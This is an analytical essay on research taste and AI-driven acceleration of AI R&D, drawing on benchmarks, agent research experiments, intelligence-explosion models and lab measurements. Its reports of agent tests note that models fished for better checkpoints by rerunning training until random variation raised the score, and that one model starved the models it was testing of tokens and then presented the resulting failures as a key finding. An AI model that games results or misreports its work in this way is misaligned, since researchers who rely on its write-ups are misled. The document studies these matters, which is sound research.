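Suppose a laboratory has a list of 1,000 possible experiments, and 10 of them would each produce a useful finding. A researcher with no taste picks at random, so 1 pick in 100 is useful. For a researcher with good taste, 1 pick in 10 is useful, until the useful experiments run out.

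| Experiments the laboratory can run | Findings without taste | Findings with good taste | Advantage of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 times |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | None |

If AI makes experiments cheap enough to run all 1,000, the only benefit of taste is getting the findings sooner.

But AI can also make taste matter more. Suppose it expands the list to 100,000 experiments, 1,000 of them useful, while trials stay so expensive that the laboratory can still run only 50. Picking at random would still produce half a finding on average, but perfect taste would produce 50, up from 10. Drug development is somewhat like this, because AI can design many more molecules than companies can afford to test in patients.

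Running every experiment also produces many misleading results. If 5 percent of the useless experiments appear to work by chance, the full list gives about 50 false successes alongside the 10 real ones. Repeating all 60 is routine work and would leave only two or three false ones. But repetition shows only whether a result is real. If people also have to judge whether each result matters, their reading time becomes the new limit.

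Routine labor can replace taste where someone can list the options, trials are cheap, and a score shows which ones worked. OpenAI and Ginkgo's search through 36,000 reactions came close to meeting these conditions. Replacing taste is harder when each result determines what to try next. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible paths.

### Taste in forecasts of AI progress

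Forecasters have used the idea of research taste mostly to predict how fast AI could improve AI. Leading companies have a limited number of chips for experiments, so engineers who could write code instantly would soon be waiting for results. AI 2027 therefore expects progress to hit sharply diminishing returns unless AI also chooses experiments better than people do. It estimates that AI able to do all the coding of a company's best engineers would make algorithmic progress about 5 times as fast. AI that could also do everything else the best researchers do, including choosing experiments, would make it about 25 times as fast.

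In the later AI Futures Model, from the same group, taste multiplies the chips available for experiments, so doubling taste is worth as much as doubling the chips. The model sets the very best researchers' taste at 3.7 times the typical level and averages taste over everyone at a company. On that average, the top 0.3 percent supply only about 1 percent of the company's taste. One reader objected that they must contribute more, since they set the direction for everyone else. One of the modelers agreed that something other than an average might work better, and added that the model doesn't really cover how human and AI taste might complement each other.

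The model includes a scenario called a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste produces better AI, which has better taste still, and each round is faster than the last even if the number of chips stays fixed. The model's original estimates put the chance of this scenario at 51 percent.

### Choosing experiments when there is a score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of this multiplier. It separates taste from coding by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test reads the problem, describes an experiment in words and interprets the results. A second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run gets 40 hours on a single chip and can do only one experiment at a time. The eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

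Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts' runs. The best models' multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if this trend continues and applies to research at leading companies, the AI Futures Model's chance of a taste-only singularity rises from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence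 moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

Both conditions are doubtful. The three-month figure rests on less than a year of data, and it measures how quickly models reached their scores. The final scores themselves showed no acceleration and doubled only every 14.6 months. Models may have become much quicker at finding what a good expert would find without going much further. The tasks also had quick feedback and a numerical score, and somebody had already chosen the problem. Even so, the results are good evidence that AI can choose experiments well in tasks like these, and many people would have said that required human judgment.

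Political science offers a similar result without a numerical score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics that could separate cause from effect. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which were which. They preferred GPT-4's designs only 9 percent of the time, but from January 2026 the designs from almost all of the newest models beat Snyder's. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, events that happen to separate otherwise similar groups. But Snyder had to carry out his studies with real data, while a proposal can look convincing and turn out to be impossible.

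### Good engineering and poor judgment

AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Several tests since then have given AI agents plenty of computing power and let them run a whole research project, and the results mostly support this expectation.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that weren't yet public. One was about controlling a language model's personas, and the other about detecting when data in tables differ from the data a model was trained on. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale, as if reviewing for a leading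 AI conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken machines and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and resembled the human authors' early ideas.

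The agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak, so they gave up too early on promising ideas. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents also kept going too long with papers that weren't working. AI reviewers, which they had to consult, raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They never started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of the money for running the model unspent.

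Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent couldn't just report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. They disagreed among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or just couldn't give up their first conclusions.

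In a second test, which had a more definite target, Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper on this method or had internet access, and each got 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. The model apparently did this by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

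Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Someone who relied on the write-ups could have wasted a lot of time on methods that did very little.

This test measures the ability to carry out an idea as well as taste. Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training and still failed to match it. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but abandoned it after several bad results, which looks like another failure to know when to persist. The comparison is also harsh because Epoch AI chose a successful human project, and many human teams with the same question would have found nothing worth publishing.

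*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in a test on everyday research work. Models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 percent of runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. The tasks came from a single organization, whose staff also set the standard, but they resemble ordinary research more closely than automatically scored tasks do.

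These failures are hard to reconcile with Opus 5.5's success against human experts. Model age is part of the explanation, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both well behind the best models now. But Hong tried Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on the same kind of everyday work, and they still fell short. Having a score probably matters more. With a score, an agent can detect immediately that its approach isn't working, and it doesn't have to decide what counts as success.

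### Choosing the question

Nobody has a good way to score the importance of a research question, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used experts' opinions. They collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Most other models were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

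The human figure comes from researchers who first judged the proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Discussion and keeping only confident judgments raised this to 68 percent, and keeping only pairs of proposals with a large gap in scores raised it to 77 percent. A reader of the *TASTE* post objected that the models had no chance to discuss their answers. Each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points because there are so few pairs of proposals.

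In the political science test, graders usually thought the questions in Snyder's papers were more valuable than the models' questions. But the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a question partly because someone they respect has asked it. If so, AI would have no definite standard to meet. This is probably not the full explanation, since some questions have clearly mattered more than others in hindsight. Experts may be able to recognize a very good or very bad question but not reliably rank the many in between.

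Citations are another possible standard. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes an experiment with 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read a summary of each paper's core idea and predicted which papers would gain citations fastest. All three did badly. But nobody tested how well people would do, and the models are now old. Citations also depend partly on how fashionable the topic is and how famous the authors are.

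### More papers and more progress

If AI makes studies much easier to carry out but good questions stay scarce, researchers will probably publish many more papers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the two-paper test, argued in a 2025 essay that this might not speed up science and could even slow it down. The number of papers published each year has grown enormously over the past century, while progress by several measures has stayed flat or slowed, so a lack of papers doesn't seem to be what holds science back. They compared AI tools that increase output to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth.

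Limited attention causes one such delay. Johan Chu and James Evans found in 2021 that in fields that publish very many papers a year, citations go increasingly to already famous papers. Readers who can't keep up fall back on work they know, so a new idea has less chance of being noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI could help scientists get more out of a bad theory. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth could always improve their predictions by adding more circles. With better tools for adding them, they might have taken even longer to question the theory.

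An experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) shows what this kind of growth might look like. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and posted on a shared server. The agents produced few new ideas, but they were good at catching mistakes when they ran the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

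The history of paper counts is only suggestive, because science might have slowed even more without all those papers. Some kinds of routine work also reduce how much researchers have to read. An AI system that redoes a systematic review in two days turns hundreds of studies into one answer. AI could also filter new papers, but only if it can tell good from bad. In the two-paper test, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review rounds, and the experts agreed with them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the reviewers could recognize quality, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

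In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring rapid progress on goals with a clear measure, such as making AI systems more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress in general.

### Whether AI can learn taste

Some people think of taste as a gift that a few scientists have and can't explain. Others think it is a sense for what will work, which researchers develop gradually by making thousands of small predictions and seeing which ones fail. AI should be able to develop it that way too, perhaps faster, because it can learn from far more experiments than anyone could run in a lifetime.

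One kind of taste, judging which of two ideas will work better, does seem trainable. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs of ideas from AI papers, labeled with which idea had performed better. With a tool for looking up related papers, the trained model picked the better idea in 77 percent of new pairs. Leading models without this training did no better than guessing. On ideas about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for human experts. But all of these ideas came from published papers, so somebody had already decided that they were worth testing.

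Practice without further training has worked less well. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but got no better at it.

Training also needs a reliable signal. Experts' preferences are noisy if researchers agree on only 53 percent of pairs before they talk, and a model trained on citations might mostly learn what is popular. Real outcomes are a better signal, but in some fields they arrive slowly. An AI researcher can find out within hours whether a change to a training method helped, while someone who picks a protein as a drug target may wait ten years to learn whether the choice was good. Most of the targets nobody picks are never tested.

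AI is likely to acquire research taste first in fields where experiments are quick and cheap, because it will have more results to learn from. There, it can also most easily make up for poor taste by trying everything. Good choices matter most in fields where each trial is slow and expensive, but AI will have the fewest results to learn from in those fields.

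## AI research as a test case

AI research is probably the field where fast, plentiful routine labor could do the most. Nearly all the work happens on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Researchers can often measure within hours whether a change has made a model better. A better model can then speed up the next round of work by writing code and running experiments for the people building its successor. If routine labor does little here, it is unlikely to transform fields with slower experiments and vaguer results. Success would be harder to generalize from, because few other fields have all these advantages.

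### What the work consists of

Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than 60 tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category covers monitoring training runs, maintaining large chip clusters and keeping released models working. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. A rating of 2 means AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, people have little or no involvement.

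A low rating can mean that a task needs new ideas, or just that AI is bad at something people do reliably. Watching a training run and restarting it when it fails is clearly routine, but deciding whether to try a new training recipe in a much larger run often isn't. Epoch AI tried to list such decisions separately because people disagree about them.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) ranks the tasks roughly by how hard they seem to automate. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The last column of the table is a rough judgment.

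| Rung | Examples | Routine? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing and debugging code, managing clusters of chips | Mostly |
| Conducting experiments | Implementing them, gathering and analyzing data | Mostly |
| Ideation | Proposing experiments, drawing lessons from results | Partly |
| Strategy and leadership | Setting directions and priorities | Mostly not |

The first two rungs are roughly a research engineer's job, and the last two are roughly a research scientist's. AI already does a lot of the engineering. One employee of a leading company told the workshop that he was using AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

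### When better software speeds up its own improvement

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI took over all of this work while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would improve the software again. But each improvement would be harder to find than the last. A software intelligence explosion happens if the feedback from better software outweighs this growing difficulty.

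Forethought, a research organization, illustrates this with an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can now run two AI researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

| Papers needed for each doubling | AI researchers at work | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
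| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the first row, progress fades. In the last, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory the software would improve without limit within eight months, but it would run into physical limits first.

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. For software to double once, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since the AI workforce doubles each time too, each doubling takes

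2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This is less than one when r is above one, so progress speeds up. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even this fading case would make software about 30 times as good in a little under a year.

Forethought collected estimates of r from Epoch AI, which mostly used the number of researchers in a field to measure effort.

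| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |

The image-recognition estimate is probably the most relevant, but it could plausibly be from 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures the computation needed to train a model, while the example above depends on the computation needed to run one. For current AI, Forethought's best guess was 1 to 4, partly because software also gains new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. Forethought lowered that guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips, since all historical progress happened while computing power was growing.

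Falling research productivity doesn't rule out acceleration, because r is the inverse of β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A β of about 3 for the US economy gives an r of only a third, but a β of 0.2 for chips gives an r of 5.

### If AI does only the familiar part

Forethought's model assumes that AI does every research task, including forming hypotheses and choosing experiments. With routine labor alone, the result is quite different.

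*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model that treats research tasks as complements and separates two effects of better AI: more research labor from each chip, and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. If AI did only familiar work, that share would eventually stop shrinking. The tasks left to people would then limit research, however much AI labor the chips could supply.

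As a rough calculation, suppose r is 1.4 and the first doubling takes a month. If AI does all the research, each doubling takes 0.82 times as long as the last, and five doublings take 3.5 months. If AI has already sped up research as much as people's remaining tasks allow, total effort stops growing. Each doubling then takes 1.64 times as long as the last, and five take 17 months. So even with r above 1, progress from routine labor would start fast and then slow, unless AI kept taking over more of people's tasks.

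### Experiments need chips

Even if AI did every research task, it would still have to test its ideas on a limited number of chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an online post by one of the people behind Forethought's report, works out how serious this could be. It uses the weak-links formula with two inputs, research labor and computing power, and gives them equal weight. If labor becomes unlimited while chips stay fixed, progress speeds up by at most

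2^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With some rounding, the post turns this into a maximum speed-up of about sixfold. (Exactly 0.7 gives fivefold.)

| Elasticity (σ) | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
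| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ, and nobody has measured σ over anything close to the relevant range. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labor to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. These studies also mostly measure the effect of adding workers, rather than the effect of workers thinking faster or better.

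One reply in the post is that researchers need experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. A skeptic could object that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models and grow as fast as those models do. But the post points out that the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet software progress continued. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

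The post gives the most weight to the reply that some ways of improving AI, such as building better tools around an existing model, don't depend on large experiments. A limited supply of chips would then prevent an explosion only if it held back every route to better AI.

A commenter objected that the formula can't be right if it always starts from equal weights. It would then imply that a company with today's chips but only one slow researcher could become only a few times as fast by adding billions of superintelligent colleagues. Yet today's companies are already far more than a few times as fast as that one researcher would be. The ceiling therefore depends on whether companies are currently shorter of labor or of chips.

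The post's guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a limited supply of chips would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. The post puts the chance of an explosion despite limited chips at 10 to 40 percent, counting only gains within a year that are equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training computation.

Training time is a separate problem, because the largest models take months to train. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could cut the run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computation into the model. But each new model would be less capable than if it had been trained for the full time.

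### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research, using data on computing power and wages at leading AI companies. In their baseline model, computing power and labor are strong substitutes, so limited computing power wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. In their second model, σ is close to zero, and extra labor is nearly useless without extra computing power.

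The models give different values of σ because the baseline measures computing power, while the second also accounts for frontier experiments needing more and more of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computing power halves relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by using eight times as much of it per researcher. In the baseline, this implies a σ of 3 (2³ = 8). But if a frontier experiment now also needs eight times as much computing power, each experiment costs four times as much relative to pay, yet the number of experiments per researcher hasn't changed. The second model would then give a σ of zero.

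Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and more data of the same kind won't settle the question. If small experiments are enough, a large supply of AI labor could design, run and analyze a great many of them.

### What AI companies report

Companies' own measurements are the most direct evidence so far, though they don't all agree. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here meant AI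 helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements could be true, since AI may have supplied some of the growing research effort that a steady pace requires. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and releasing models more often isn't the same as making faster progress.

OpenAI set out to build an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its report *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that it has done so and that its researchers now write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind these gains. For every human workday in its research organization, AI agents run for the equivalent of 3.1 workdays. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures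 how long agents run, not what they discover.

OpenAI published newer measurements in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs. But they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Engineers already know how to do much of this coding, so these failures are mostly evidence against premise 2, that AI can do familiar work, and little evidence about new ideas.

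By mid-2026, AI was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software, and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what this implies for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is one, then eight times as much code makes each researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Progress also depends on chips, and a rough adjustment for that lowers the figure to about 1.8.

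Kwa (2026) found that the estimate for researchers changes little with the elasticity, but some colleagues at METR disagreed with the conclusion. For example, if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and half of the code has little value, useful code has risen only about 2.7-fold, and researchers would be about 1.6 times as productive.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR has since done the most thorough outside study of a single company, Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times, with a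 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, that guess implies that AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to the figure from Kwa's calculation. Some experts had expected less. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

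Anthropic's own estimate was similar, although its public wording was more cautious. In August it wrote in the public version of a document that AI hadn't yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of the main indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80 percent figure is therefore an informed judgment that outsiders have to take largely on trust.

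Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that a shortage of chips or ideas hasn't already stopped the gains. It is weaker evidence about what happens later, since Toner and colleagues point out that it's hard to tell whether a bottleneck doesn't exist or just hasn't started to matter.

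### Labor, judgment and new ideas

Most of these measurements count code, experiments or hours of work by agents, and don't record who had the ideas. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. If that is typical, the leading companies are close to a real-world test of the claim about routine labor, because AI supplies much of the labor and people supply most of the ideas. Under those conditions, AI research, a field unusually well suited to AI, has become perhaps twice as fast, which is a large gain for a single year but far less than a tenfold speedup.

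Individual tasks have sped up far more. On Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it run about four times as fast. If AI can do this and the whole company still moves only twice as fast, then experiments, human decisions or familiar work that AI can't yet do are taking up the time.

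The division between human ideas and AI labor is also starting to blur. Anthropic chose 129 moments when a researcher had gone somewhat off course and asked Claude models what to do next. *The Capitalist's Conscience* reports that another Claude model preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's actual next step 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. Choosing moments when people had done badly favored the models, but the test suggests that some of the recent speed-up may come from better decisions as well as more labor. Inventing something new still seems harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both failed to match a recent training method that people devised.

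New ideas from people can change the pace too. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures became about two to three times as fast when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. AI doing research can't have been the main cause, because AI systems were much less useful to researchers at the time. So one good idea can matter as much as all the AI labor that METR measured. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that already included the first reasoning models, so their arrival probably doesn't explain the newer speed-up.

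Toner and colleagues describe two ways the pattern could continue. The tasks AI can't do might stay the same and limit how much research speeds up overall, as in Amdahl's law. Or researchers might keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution from people, so that AI research moves very fast while people remain central to it. In the second case, routine labor would be worth more than one would estimate from a fixed list of today's tasks, but it would never be enough by itself.

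Routine labor could also transform science indirectly, by helping people build AI that has new ideas. Even then, the effects might take time to reach other fields. Some of the workshop's participants thought that AI able to do AI research would be general enough to succeed at many other tasks. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, or long series of experiments in the physical world.
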